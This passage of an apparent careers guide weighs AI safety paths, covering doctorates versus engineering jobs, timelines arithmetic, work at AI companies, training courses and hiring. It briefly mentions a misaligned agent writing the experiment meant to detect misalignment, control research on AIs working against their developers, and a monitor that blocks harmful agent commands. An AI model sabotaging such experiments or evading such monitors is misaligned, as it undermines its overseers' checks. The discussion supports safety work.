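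The third test is whether you meet the rough admission standard for a top-20 doctoral programme in machine learning. In 2022, Rogers-Smith estimated this as one first-author paper at a workshop (a smaller meeting, often held alongside a conference, where it is easier to get a paper accepted) and one paper as about third author at a major conference such as NeurIPS or ICML. The standard for a top-10 programme is higher, and both may well have risen since.

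This bar measures whether someone has already done research that reviewers accepted, and whether experienced researchers were willing to work with them. It therefore depends on access and luck as well as ability. A student at a university with no machine learning group may have nobody to write a paper with. Timing matters too, because papers accepted after someone applies don't count. Rogers-Smith suggests asking whether you could reach the bar within 6 to 12 months of full-time research after an undergraduate degree, which is fairer than asking whether you have already reached it.

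For theoretical work, Rogers-Smith proposes spending about 50 hours reading on one topic and another 50 trying to say something new about it, such as a solution to the security camera problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. The trial is meant to show whether the person enjoys the work and feels they are making progress, so coming up with nothing isn't a bad result.

### Redesigning the tests for coding agents

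Both engineering tests depend on the candidate writing the code. An AI agent can now reproduce most papers when it has the original code and data, and can often find a bug in a library faster than the person supervising it. A finished reproduction may therefore show only that the candidate had access to an agent.

It makes more sense to allow agents and test whether the candidate understands the result, because the old test, without agents, would measure a job that few people still do. In *The Engineering Foundations in Empirical AI Safety*, Liu warns that researchers with little software training now get agents to write safety experiments, and that these can contain mistakes that are hard to spot. In the worst case, a misaligned agent writes the experiment meant to detect misalignment in another agent.

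In a redesigned reproduction, the candidate could choose a small experiment, write down what result they expect and what would make them distrust it, and let an agent write the code. Someone with research experience would then question them about 20 choices, such as why the method is compared with this baseline, why there were five runs, and why the run that crashed was left out. The candidate would answer without the agent's help. "The agent chose it" would count as a wrong answer unless the candidate could say what the alternatives were and why they would be worse.

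The questioner then plants five mistakes in the code, at least two of which leave the results looking plausible, and the candidate has to find them. Candidates can also predict what would happen if, for example, the model had half as much training data, and then run the experiment. People who only watched the agent work tend to struggle here.

The library test needs less help from other people. The candidate picks a serious bug that the maintainers have already fixed, goes back to the version before the fix, and asks an agent for three different repairs. They choose one, write down why, and compare their reasoning with the maintainers' discussion. This also avoids sending unchecked code to busy volunteers.

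The hard part is finding someone to question you. Two learners can question each other, which is less reliable but much better than having no questioner. You can also get good questions from a language model, though it may accept a wrong answer that sounds right.

### Trials for management, operations and policy

A would-be research manager can offer to meet two people weekly for six weeks while they work on their own projects, perhaps for a course. At the start, each person writes down what they plan to finish. At the end, the manager checks whether they finished it, whether they dropped any work that wasn't worth continuing, and whether they would choose to keep meeting. Strangers are better for this than friends, who will probably say something kind. The manager should also notice how it felt when somebody else got the credit.

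A trial of operations work might be organising a one-day workshop for 30 people on a fixed budget. The organiser has to find a room, follow up with speakers, deal with a cancellation and pay everyone on time. Some people find this satisfying, and others are soon miserable.

Employers' work tests are better still, because they use real tasks and often pay. *From Comfort Zone to Frontiers of Impact* is a career-changer's account of applying for 27 jobs and doing seven work tests in the first four months of 2025. The tests took 27 hours and paid $1,510 in total, or about $56 an hour.

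For policy, Ngo advises picking one narrow topic and trying to become expert in it by writing as well as reading. His list of topics includes how to detect hidden data centres and how the US government could audit technology companies. He thinks someone with no background could plausibly write something within six months that adds to what the field knows. He also thinks people analyse too much and propose too little.

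Six months is a long time for a first trial. A shorter one is to take a bill that mentions AI, spend two weekends writing a two-page memo that recommends one change to its text, and send the memo to someone who has worked for a legislator. If that person replies that the change is sensible but no committee would ever take it up, a writer who wants to find out why may be suited to this kind of work.

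### Arguments for a doctorate

Gleave's *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* makes the most careful argument for a doctorate, but the argument applies only to people who want to lead research. Trying out an idea can easily take six months, while an experienced supervisor can often tell within minutes that it is a dead end, and why. A student who proposes an idea every week therefore gets about 26 judgements in the six months that someone working alone might spend testing one idea.

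Gleave advises students to learn to predict their supervisor's judgements, and those of other professors and senior students. Eventually the students will start to disagree with their supervisor for good reasons, which Gleave takes as a sign that they are becoming research leads.

Doctoral students can also pursue their own ideas, which engineers often can't do because managers set the agenda at many companies and nonprofits. Gleave estimates that three to five years of funding gives a student time to try two or more ambitious projects. Independent researchers have the same freedom but usually no mentor, and Gleave thinks most people need at least an hour of mentoring every two weeks.

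Professors need a doctorate, and most research leads have one. The number of leads with doctorates is weaker evidence that a doctorate helps people become leads than it looks, because doctoral programmes select people who were already good at research, and some of them would have become leads anyway.

According to a reply to a critic in the discussion under Gleave's essay, even a student with a mediocre supervisor learns to include a baseline, repeat runs and report uncertainty, while safety research by people who had neither a PhD nor close mentoring often lacks these basics. These habits are useful, but a good engineering team can teach them in months.

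Two academics made newer arguments for doctorates in autumn 2026. In *On the Value of Doing a PhD in the Age of AI*, Isola (2026) tells his students at MIT that becoming an expert will still take about as many hours as before, and that people will want experts who understand each part of what AI systems do. He also thinks a doctorate suits a time of rapid change, because students can follow the research wherever it goes. In *In an AI era, PhDs will be more important than ever*, Chu (2026) argues that keeping a human "in the loop" is useless if the human no longer knows enough to notice the AI's mistakes.

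Chu's point is a good reason for society to train experts, but a weaker reason for any one person to do a doctorate, since people can also build expertise in a job. Isola's point is more useful to someone deciding whether to do one, but only if the supervisor lets students change direction.

### Arguments against a doctorate

80,000 Hours says a PhD takes four to six years and warns that it can be isolating and frustrating. In *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, someone who quit a doctorate in AI safety in Germany writes that students meet their supervisor perhaps once a week, and that the supervisor often isn't an expert on their topic. A project takes months, and its success then depends on reviewers whose decisions can seem random.

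The same former student argues that most academic papers have no effect outside academia. People inside an AI company hear about urgent problems as they arise, while academics may spend years on a problem that doesn't matter. Universities also have much less computing power and little or no access to the inner workings of the best models. The former student regularly dropped ideas for experiments for lack of computing power. These limits affect some work less, such as building evaluations.

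Gleave agrees that many doctoral students have mental health problems and get little support, though he suspects that independent researchers and staff at some safety nonprofits do about as badly. He thinks people in more structured jobs are often better off. Rogers-Smith warns that depression, anxiety and ADHD make a doctorate much harder. These conditions don't rule out a doctorate, but a student with any of them should prioritize a supportive supervisor over a famous one.

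Students can also lose much of the training by handing the work to AI. *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?* (Gross, Shvadron and Zhang, 2026) found AI-generated writing in 29% of US science and engineering dissertations filed in 2026, and in none from before 2023. Graduates who had used it were more likely to go into industry than others from the same programme and year. That may be because students already bound for industry care less about their thesis, but the findings still suggest that a doctorate is now weaker evidence of what its holder can do unaided.

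The field also moves quickly, so a student who spends three years on one technique may well see it become obsolete. Financial Express' *‘Law and Med school are no longer safe’* quotes Jad Tarifi, who founded Google's first generative AI team and took a doctorate in AI in 2012, as saying "AI itself is going to be gone by the time you finish a PhD". That prediction is too sweeping to plan around, since new safety problems have kept appearing as models improve.

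The former student says that middling to good doctoral programmes are often easier to get into than AI safety organisations, and considers this a legitimate reason to do a doctorate. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* recommends that even people who would prefer a job apply as a backup. Almost a year passes between applying and starting, so someone who applies only after their job applications have failed may have to wait another year.

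### Whether short AI timelines settle the matter

"Timelines" are estimates of when AGI will arrive. If AGI is three years away, a five-year training course looks like a poor choice. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, an Anthropic researcher, has warned doctoral students that AI will disrupt their careers. According to Isola's summary, Sohl-Dickstein argues that anyone who expects AGI should concentrate on work that will produce results before it becomes obsolete.

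80,000 Hours argues that the choice between these jobs and a doctorate doesn't depend much on AGI timelines. A person may be several times more effective in work that suits them, which can outweigh a few years' delay. Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so the harm from the delay is uncertain too. Doctoral students can do useful research while they train, and they can leave if the evidence changes.

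Lawsen takes the same view in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* but gives some exceptions. If AGI comes soon, it will probably come from models like today's best ones, which are harder to study at a university. Students can't be sure of getting a topic relevant to safety. Starting a doctorate without first checking whether one could go straight into a job also looks more clearly like a mistake.

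Gleave is more willing to base the choice on AI timelines. He estimates that becoming a research lead takes about five years, so training for that role makes little sense for someone who expects transformative AI within five years. Someone who expects it in ten would have about five years left to work as a lead.

People now expect transformative AI sooner than they did when those arguments first appeared. The 80,000 Hours guide treats it as plausible by the end of the 2030s. In an interview 80,000 Hours recorded in May 2026, Todd cited Jack Clark's estimate of a 60% chance that AI will be able to do AI research by the end of 2028. A student who applied for a doctorate this winter would start in autumn 2027 and finish in 2031 at the earliest.

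Todd suggests that young people plan for a timeline slightly longer than the shortest one. Each person's help counts for more in the shortest scenario, because fewer people are working on it and the world is less prepared for it. But a new graduate can do little by 2029, and someone with ten years' experience might be able to do 10 or 100 times as much. Established professionals have less to gain from more training, so they can concentrate on the shortest timeline.

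A rough calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Count a year of safety work in a job as 1, and a year of a four-year doctorate as d. Afterwards, each year of work is k times as useful as it would have been after four years in the job. Let s be the chance, each year, that human safety research still matters a year later. Ignoring retirement, the doctorate comes out ahead if

(k − 1) × s⁴ > (1 − d) × (1 − s⁴).

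The left side is what the doctorate adds later, and the right side is what you give up while earning it. The table shows the value that k must exceed.

| Yearly chance that the window closes | Chance that it stays open for four years | k needed if a doctoral year counts as 0.3 | k needed if it counts as 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66% | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 20% | 41% | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 30% | 24% | 3.2 | 1.9 |

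If a doctoral year is worth as much as a year in a job, the doctorate is the better choice as long as k exceeds 1, and timelines don't matter. 80,000 Hours describes this case when it says that doctoral work could be as good as early work elsewhere. Timelines matter a great deal for a student whose topic has nothing to do with safety. For someone who would hate doctoral work and learn little from it, k is below 1, so no timeline is long enough to justify a doctorate.

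The 80,000 Hours answer is therefore right for people with a good supervisor and a relevant topic. It was more convincing when most people expected to have decades to do useful work. If there is a 30% chance each year that this time will run out, even a good doctorate would have to nearly double a person's later usefulness to be worth the delay.

### A worked case

Suppose Hannah has been a software engineer at a London payments company for four years. She earns £70,000, has a computer science degree and has never published a paper. She can spare 15 hours a week for 20 weeks, or 300 hours, without leaving her job.

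| Weeks | Trial | Result that favours engineering | Result that favours a doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 (30 hours) | Weekend tasks in choosing, building and helping | She loses track of time while building | She keeps wanting to change the question |
| 3–10 (120 hours) | Reproduces a small paper with an agent, then faces 20 questions and five planted mistakes | She can defend nearly every choice and enjoys finding the mistakes | She does well, but mostly wants to know whether the paper's conclusion is true |
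| 11–16 (90 hours) | Runs a follow-up experiment of her own | It works, but researchers find the question dull | Researchers would like to know the answer, and a failed first attempt makes her keener |
| 17–18 (30 hours) | Helps two learners plan their projects | She wants to fix their code | She wants to argue about their hypotheses |
| 19–20 (30 hours) | Applies for jobs, does a work test, talks to engineers and doctoral students | The engineers' ordinary week appeals to her | The students' worst month sounds bearable |

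If the learners finish their projects and those were Hannah's two best weeks, she should look at research management. If she has dreaded every session by week 10, she should stop and try policy or operations, or keep her current job.

She defends 17 of the 20 choices and finds four of the five mistakes. Of the two researchers who read her follow-up experiment, one thinks it could become a workshop paper and the other thinks the answer was obvious. She is clearly a capable engineer, and her research taste is promising but unproven. Without publications she has little chance at a top-20 programme, but a British university offers her a place with a kind supervisor who works on medical images. The AI Security Institute offers her a job as a research engineer.

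The next table compares her income over the five years after she starts each path, before tax and without pay rises. The salaries come from job adverts, except for her current one, and the figures assume she gets the job. The doctoral stipend of £22,000 a year for four years is an assumption, and she should replace it with the figure in her offer.

| Path | Calculation | Five-year total |
|---|---|---|
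| Present job | 5 × £70,000 | £350,000 |
| Research manager at MATS, lowest advertised salary | 5 × £85,000 | £425,000 |
| AI Security Institute, middle of the range for one team | 5 × £90,000 | £450,000, plus pension |
| Anthropic in London, lowest advertised salary | 5 × £250,000 | £1,250,000, plus equity |
| Doctorate, then a year at the AI Security Institute | 4 × £22,000 + £90,000 | £178,000 |
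| Doctorate, then a year at Anthropic | 4 × £22,000 + £250,000 | £338,000 |

The doctorate would cost her £272,000 compared with the institute's job. British doctoral stipends are normally free of income tax, so the difference in take-home pay is smaller. If the degree later helped her reach the top of the institute's range, £145,000, she would earn £55,000 a year more than the £90,000 in the table. She would then recover the £272,000 in about five years. But the institute also promotes engineers without doctorates, so the degree might account for only part of that increase.

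Hannah asks several research leads how much a doctorate would add. Their guesses for k average 1.7, so each later year of her work would be 70% more useful. She puts the yearly chance of the window closing at 20%, and counts a year of research on medical images as 0.3 of a year in safety. With these estimates, k would have to be at least 2.0 for the doctorate to be worth it, so, money aside, she should take the job.

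The doctorate becomes the better choice if the supervisor lets her work on whether language models hide their reasoning, because a doctoral year might then count as 0.7, which lowers the necessary k to 1.4. It is also the better choice if she keeps working on medical images but puts the yearly chance at 10% instead of 20%. If she has a child to support and no savings, she should probably take the job in all of these cases.

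None of these numbers is precise, and someone who wanted a particular answer could easily choose inputs to produce it. Hannah can still use the calculation to decide what to find out next. She can't learn much more about when AGI will arrive, but she can ask the supervisor on Monday about changing the topic.

You can also take the job first and do a doctorate later. Gleave thinks a year or two as a research contributor can be a good start for a future research lead, provided the job leads to publications and a strong reference. He warns that the pay cut on starting the doctorate will feel enormous, and suggests keeping to a strict budget from the beginning of the job. You can also start a doctorate and then leave it. The former German student planned, before starting the doctorate, to reconsider it later, and found that this made it easier to leave.

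### Common misjudgements

People are often too quick to read slow early progress as a lack of talent. 80,000 Hours notes that people can come to enjoy work as they get better at it, so a beginner who has spent three evenings on an installation error has learned very little about whether they would like research. Comparing the fifth week with the first is more informative. If the same kinds of mistake still take as long to find, even though a patient mentor has tried to help, the lack of progress starts to suggest a poor fit.

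Others choose engineering to avoid rejection. They have heard, correctly, that conferences turn down good papers, and they conclude that they prefer building things. But employers reject most applicants for engineering jobs too. These people can ask themselves which path they would take if they had already been accepted for both. Some strong engineers make the opposite mistake and apply for research posts instead of engineering ones. Jones thought many did so because they expected engineers to spend their time tidying up researchers' prototypes. They then did worse as applicants because employers weren't judging them on their main strengths.

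Enjoying a master's thesis is some evidence that a doctorate would suit you, but a thesis lasts only months, and the doctorate will probably involve a different topic and supervisor.

Gleave writes that the best option on one path is usually far better than the median option on another, so it is also a mistake to compare the average doctorate with the average job. Although he wrote an essay in favour of doctorates, he would probably prefer an engineering job at a top safety nonprofit to a doctorate at a low-ranked university where nobody works on safety.

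Finally, people ask for honest advice with questions like "Do you think I could do this?", which invite encouragement and make honesty difficult. Rogers-Smith suggests telling advisers how helpful it would be to learn early that you should switch to something else. Few people will tell you this unless you invite them to.

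## Judging whether a particular job reduces risk

A job can suit someone well and still do little to reduce risk, or even add to it. Supporting work reduces risk mostly by enabling other people's work. An engineer whose tool saves each of ten researchers a tenth of their time adds about as much as one more researcher would.

A job can do more to reduce risk if it removes a bottleneck. Suppose a team thinks of ten good experiments a month but can run only four. Another research lead would only add ideas to the queue, while an engineer might let the team run six experiments a month. Once the team can run all ten, another engineer would add almost nothing.

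Some jobs matter because nobody else would do them. Rerunning a widely cited experiment, for example, brings little credit, so a wrong result can stand for years.

### What one hire adds

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if a person takes a job and what would happen if they didn't. It is often much smaller than the value of the work, because an employer that loses its first choice can usually hire its second choice.

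Suppose a nonprofit that tests AI agents offers an engineer a one-year post. Call the value of her year's work 100.

| If she declines | Calculation | What she adds by accepting |
|---|---|---|
| The second choice starts at once and does 80% as well | 100 − 80 | 20 |
| The second choice starts at once and does 90% as well | 100 − 90 | 10 |
| The post stays empty for three months, then the 80% candidate starts | 100 − 0.75 × 80 | 40 |
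| The post stays empty all year | 100 − 0 | 100 |

If she accepts and the second-choice candidate takes another safety job and adds 15 there, her acceptance is worth 35 in the first case instead of 20. But if she could add 50 somewhere else, she should turn the post down.

Applicants almost never know these numbers. Employers rarely tell a candidate who came second, and can't be sure how well that person would have done. Small errors matter, because her impact is halved if the second choice would have been 90% as good instead of 80%. Nobody can measure the 100 either. Researchers disagree about which safety work helps, and 80,000 Hours notes that some of them think particular approaches increase the risk.

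A candidate can get rough evidence of how much difference she would make by asking how long the post has been open and what the employer would do if she declined. "We'd have to start again" suggests a much larger effect than "we have two other strong finalists". Pay is another clue. Government institutes can't match the salaries at AI companies, so their second choice may be much weaker, or they may not have one.

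### Whether research leads matter most

Rogers-Smith thinks most people in the field agree that anyone who can set good, original research agendas should do so. He also describes impact as heavy-tailed, meaning a few people produce most of the results. He concludes from this that great work in policy, security or a support role is probably better than mediocre technical research, though people often take it as a reason for everyone to aim at leading research.

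To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an exceptional lead produces results worth 100, an ordinary lead 1 and a good contributor 5. Someone with a one-in-ten chance of becoming exceptional can expect to produce 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 1 = 10.9 as a lead, about twice what they would produce as a contributor. With a one-in-fifty chance, they can expect only about 3. On these numbers, leading has the higher expected value for anyone whose chance is above about one in 25.

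If an exceptional research lead achieves 100 times as much as an ordinary one, a contributor who makes the exceptional lead 10% more productive adds as much as ten ordinary leads. So if results are very unequal, working for an exceptional lead may be worth more than becoming an ordinary one. But exceptional leads are hard to recognise early, when help would be easiest to give, and nobody cited here has measured how unequal the results are.

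Leads could matter most on average even though managers and operations staff are in short supply. One more manager could still add more than one more lead, as the engineer did for the team with too many ideas. But a shortage makes a job valuable only for someone who can do it well, and most of the hundreds who apply for operations posts wouldn't relieve the shortage if they were hired.

80,000 Hours thinks that research leads probably have more impact in general, but that personal fit is what mainly determines a person's impact in any of these roles. That seems right for most readers, because the difference between a good and a bad research manager is probably larger than that between an average manager and an average lead. But a person can be a good fit for harmful work, and someone who is brilliant at speeding up a dangerous technology does more harm than someone who is mediocre at it.

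### The case against working at an AI company

The most serious objection to many of the jobs described above is that they help companies build the systems that might cause a catastrophe. In *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a critic always answers "No" when engineers ask whether to join a leading AI company. The critic argues that these companies mainly speed up progress towards superhuman AI, and that none is on track to make it safe.

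Even safety work can speed up AI development. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It made models easier to control, but also made them more useful and arguably sped up the whole field. Misuse filters have a similar double effect, because a company that has them can release a more dangerous model.

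In November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories call Anthropic "not a safe AI company". They accuse it of racing to build self-improving AI despite its own warnings that such AI could escape human control, of weakening its safety pledges, and of lobbying for rules that suit it. They also accuse it of using its reputation for safety to attract employees, which is relevant to anyone considering a job there.

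Some of an employer's record is easy to check. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development on its own if its safety measures were inadequate. The Center for AI Safety alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York. Its newsletter, *AISN #86*, adds that safety researchers hesitate to criticise Anthropic for fear of losing funding or jobs. If so, an applicant who asks around the field will hear too few complaints.

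More than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, have signed the statement. Some of them want AI development to stop and others want it to go faster, so the signatures are poor evidence of what an employee should do. The statement doesn't ask anyone to resign.

Some employees have resigned anyway. Jacob Coxon left in September 2026, after three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic, because he thought both companies put beating their rivals ahead of safety, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About the Dangers of AI Development* (2026). Robert O'Callahan left Google because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, as Mowshowitz reports in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*.

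80,000 Hours isn't persuaded by the common excuse that somebody else would do a harmful job anyway. A company usually offers a job to the person it expects to do it best, so accepting a harmful job makes the harm worse. High pay and fast hiring also suggest that AI companies are short of talent, in which case an extra engineer increases the total amount of work done. If the excuse were valid, it would also mean that somebody else would have done most of the good a person does in a safety job.

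### The case for working on safety inside one

Rohin Shah told Wiblin that companies' own safety teams probably do more than anyone else to determine which technical safety measures get used. He thinks outsiders should treat companies as apathetic rather than hostile. In his view, Google DeepMind does care about safety but can make only a few safety changes at a time, and making them is mostly a job for people inside the company.

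Shah runs one of these teams, so he has reason to think well of them. His account is still plausible, because outsiders can't change a model they have no access to. But he says the external research that has helped his team most came from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that worked out how to test whether a company could safely use an AI that might be working against it.

People inside also get stronger models, more computing power and more information. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* adds that they have skilled colleagues and mentors, which is especially useful to someone without a doctorate who still has a lot to learn.

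A more ambitious argument is that helping a responsible company stay ahead is good even if the job has nothing to do with safety. In a comment on *safety researchers should take public stance*, an Anthropic employee who works on making models more capable says the work is probably good on balance because it gives Anthropic more influence, but considers the faster progress a downside. The employee would probably quit if many people at rival companies felt the same way.

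Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger, made a related case in November 2026 against what he calls SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Its supporters want worried employees, including those who work on safety, to quit. According to Mowshowitz's *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander argues that an international pause would be best but probably won't happen, and that without one, a good outcome may depend on companies whose staff take the danger seriously. Mowshowitz accepts this as Alexander's strongest point, but he thinks that resignations help bring about a pause and that anyone building something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue.

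Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to the part of the argument that favours racing. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he points out that the thoughtful version of "we are the good guys, so we should get there first" leads to the same actions as the openly nationalistic version. He prefers rules that would make the world better if everybody followed them. If every company races because it trusts itself more than its rivals, they all have less time to make AI safe.

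Anthropic's defenders can point to decisions that cost it money. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, lists delaying its Mythos model, filtering biology requests very aggressively and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that these decisions were costly, though he thinks Anthropic had to make several of them for other reasons.

A company can also rank above its competitors on safety without scoring well. The Future of Life Institute, whose co-founder Max Tegmark signed the November statement, gave Anthropic the highest grade of nine companies in its 2026 safety index. That grade was a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*.

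Much of the dispute is about whether safety work at these companies can succeed in time. A commenter in *Given the above, are there any lines of reasoning* argues that if it can, joining to do that work will help far more than any speed-up in AI development will hurt. If it can't, the speed-up is the main effect of joining. Nobody knows which is true, but the answer matters more for some jobs than for others. Protecting a company's model weights from thieves is useful under almost any view of the company, while making its models more capable is useful only if the company deserves to lead. The people best placed to argue that it does usually have a financial interest in its success, because they are paid partly in its shares.

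### What 80,000 Hours advises

80,000 Hours thinks jobs in safety research, security and some kinds of governance may be among the best available, even at a company that makes the world more dangerous overall. It recommends avoiding most other jobs at such a company unless the applicant has great confidence in its leadership.

The same supporting job can have opposite effects at different employers. A recruiter at METR helps to test dangerous models, while a recruiter at an AI company mostly helps to build them. 80,000 Hours lists sales, human resources, fundraising, communications and general operations among the jobs to avoid at these companies, but makes an exception for operations staff who help a safety team work with the rest of the company.

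80,000 Hours last revised the advice substantially in August 2024, saying that events of the previous year had made it more worried about these jobs (80,000 Hours and Koehler, 2024). One outdated part is its view that improving a model after its main training is less likely to speed up AI than building a bigger one. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, so an engineer who makes it better at programming also speeds up the development of the next model.

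80,000 Hours may also be biased, because Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded its largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president. 80,000 Hours partly discloses this connection, and its advice isn't especially favorable to AI companies.

### Questions to ask about a post

A candidate should first ask what would change if the project succeeded. If the job is to test whether a new agent deletes files it was told to keep, the candidate could ask whether a 10% failure rate would delay the release or just add a paragraph to a report. A manager who can describe a past result that changed a decision gives a much better answer than one who talks about the company's mission.

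It also helps to ask who will use the result, by name if possible. An answer as vague as "the field" is worrying. This applies to nonprofits too, since even an excellent evaluation reduces risk very little if no company or official reads it.

Applicants should find out how much of the job is safety work. It is better to ask somebody on the team what they did last month than to rely on the advert, which may be out of date. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging people who applied for safety jobs to try for other roles instead. A job can also change after the person starts, particularly when a product launch is late.

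Another question is whether staff can refuse a task or speak publicly. Mowshowitz reports that AI companies discourage current employees from discussing the risk of catastrophe in public, mostly through social pressure but sometimes by withholding permission, especially at Anthropic. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. Before accepting an offer, applicants can ask to see any such agreement and ask whether anyone has turned down a project without harming their career.

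Staff do argue internally. According to CoinGape's *Anthropic and OpenAI Employees Raise Safety Concerns Over Unreleased AI Models*, Axios reported in November 2026 that some researchers at the two companies wanted to limit access to unreleased models and others wanted to stop training them. Applicants could ask what happened the last time a safety team objected to something.

Before starting, applicants should write down what would make them leave. They might decide to go if they spend less than half their time on safety for six months, or if the company releases a model that failed the company's own safety tests. A friend who doesn't work in AI can keep the list and ask about it twice a year, because people's views tend to drift towards those of their colleagues. Savings also make it easier to leave early, which can mean giving up shares that pay out over several years.

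The chance to resign dramatically is a poor reason to take a job. Coxon's departure got enormous attention, but Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, thinks this was because the public was already alarmed about AI. Many earlier warnings had gone almost unnoticed.

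## Getting hired without a doctorate

One engineer who moved into AI safety from another field says the change takes about a year, though this depends a lot on what the person can already do. A careers adviser who has spoken to hundreds of applicants thinks driven people from many backgrounds can do it in three months.

The table assumes a full-time job and a few free evenings a week. The course lengths come from the providers, and most of the other figures are rough guesses.

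| Step | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Learn the basics | 20–30 hours over a month | Nothing |
| Take a structured course | 25–40 hours online, or five weeks full-time for engineers | No fee, but the full-time course means time off work |
| Produce one piece of public work | About 100 hours over two or three months | Perhaps $100–$500 for models and computing |
| Meet people in the field | A few hours a month, from the beginning | Travel to one or two events |
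| Apply | Three to six months, at around four hours per application | Mostly evenings |
| Interviews, work tests and sometimes a trial | A few weeks to eight months | Days of leave, though some employers pay for tests |

### The basics and the main courses

A sensible aim for the first month is to be able to discuss the main risks and a few proposed solutions with someone in the field for half an hour. Applicants for operations jobs may not need much more than that. Engineers also need good Python, some PyTorch, and an understanding of how language models work, which they can get by building a very small one.

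BlueDot Impact usually starts people on *AGI Strategy*, a free online course that takes 25 hours over five days or five weeks. Each session has three hours of reading and writing, followed by a two-hour video discussion with about eight other people. Engineers can then take its *Technical AI Safety* course, which is partly for people who have built large systems but find the field academic and hard to enter.

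BlueDot Impact advertises that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months. *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, an evaluation specialist's audit of 17 training programmes, points out that BlueDot doesn't define an impactful role or explain how it got the figure. None of the 17 programmes has published a comparison with similar people who didn't take part.

By BlueDot's own count, 123 graduates of its 2022 alignment course, or 37%, were later working roughly full-time on AI safety, compared with 18 when the course began. But BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* estimates that only 20 of them, about 6% of everyone who took the course, would not have been doing so without it.

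ARENA, a much more intensive course for engineers, is held in London and provides accommodation. Participants spend up to five weeks programming in pairs, learning how to examine a model's internal workings, train models by reinforcement learning and build evaluations. Of the 571 people who applied for the May and June 2026 round, 27 started and 26 finished (ARENA, 2026). Twelve of those 26 had a doctorate or were working towards one, so applicants without one face strong competition.

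Six of the 26 had full-time safety jobs lined up when the course ended, but all six had received their offers before it began. Another six were in the middle of hiring processes. These figures don't show that ARENA gets people hired, though it is too soon to know what the others will do.

The course seems to teach people quickly. Participants rated their skill in evaluations at 3.7 out of 10 beforehand and 7.3 afterwards, and guessed that learning everything alone would have taken 9.6 weeks. One participant thought the main benefit was the structure and motivation to do the work. A disciplined engineer could therefore get much of the benefit from ten weeks of full-time study at home, but wouldn't meet other participants.

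### Why employers trust references

A course certificate has little influence on hiring for technical research. MATS Research found that employers give most weight to having worked with a candidate, or to a strong recommendation from a colleague they trust. Employers learn more from these than from interviews or even publications, and a bad hire is a serious problem because supervisors are scarce.

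An invented example shows how much a good reference can help. Out of 100 applicants, 10 could do the job with little supervision. Interviewers pass 80% of those 10 and 30% of the other 90, which makes 8 suitable people and 27 unsuitable ones, so only 23% of those who pass could do the job. Mentors who have worked with the applicants for three months also recommend 80% of the suitable ones, but only 5% of the others. That makes 8 suitable people and about 4.5 unsuitable ones, so 64% of the applicants they recommend could do the job.

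Employers told MATS Research that ordinary academic references were of little use because "every professor says their students are brilliant". They wanted known safety researchers to assess a candidate's research taste, speed, communication and independence. Anyone finishing a fellowship can ask their mentor to write about those four things while the mentor still remembers the work well.

Experienced people misjudge beginners too. The audit of training programmes cites a senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior researchers, made early on and again later. The average rating hardly changed, but the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. The researcher had first rated the two who later did best as "somewhat above average" and "below average". A reference from someone who has met the applicant twice therefore deserves much less weight than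 one from someone who has worked with them for months.

Several leaders in Barnes's survey said that one to three years' relevant experience and a short course can be enough for work outside technical research. Such experience is much easier to check, because someone who has run conferences for three years can name the events, the budgets and a manager who will confirm them. The employer then only has to teach them about AI safety, and a 25-hour course does part of that. An inexperienced researcher, by contrast, still has to learn judgement, which only a busy senior researcher can teach.

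Someone can be qualified to do a job without being the strongest applicant. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests that, even outside research, personal connections are the most promising way in for generalists.

### A good project and a weak one

Applicants without a reference can show employers public work instead. Barnes's respondents strongly recommended this because employers need to know that an applicant can do the work and is energetic and reasonable.

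BlueDot Impact (2026) lists projects by people on its courses, including aegish, a tool that uses language models to block malicious commands before a computer runs them. Two engineers could start from the same idea and get very different results.

The first engineer asks a coding agent to build such a tool over a weekend. The agent also writes 50 dangerous commands and 50 harmless ones to test it, and the tool gets all 100 right. The engineer publishes it, claiming it "secures autonomous AI". But the dangerous commands are obvious, such as wiping the whole disk, and a simple list of banned words would also catch them. The test is also small, so a tool that missed 6% of dangerous commands would still catch all 50 about one time in 20. An employer can't tell which decisions, if any, the engineer made.

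The second engineer tests whether a language model can catch more harmful commands than a list of banned words without interrupting ordinary work. She collects 1,000 harmless commands from real agent sessions and writes 200 harmful ones, many of which look innocent. A friend independently labels them all, and they discuss their disagreements. The list catches 61% of the harmful commands and the model catches 88%, but the model blocks 4% of the harmless ones. It would therefore block an agent about eight times in a session of 200 ordinary commands.

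Her two-page write-up begins with that result. In it, she shows the five worst misses, explains which code an agent wrote and how she checked it, and includes what a stranger needs to rerun the test in ten minutes. An interviewer could ask her about any of it. She also admits that her tool isn't ready to use, which makes the rest easier to believe.

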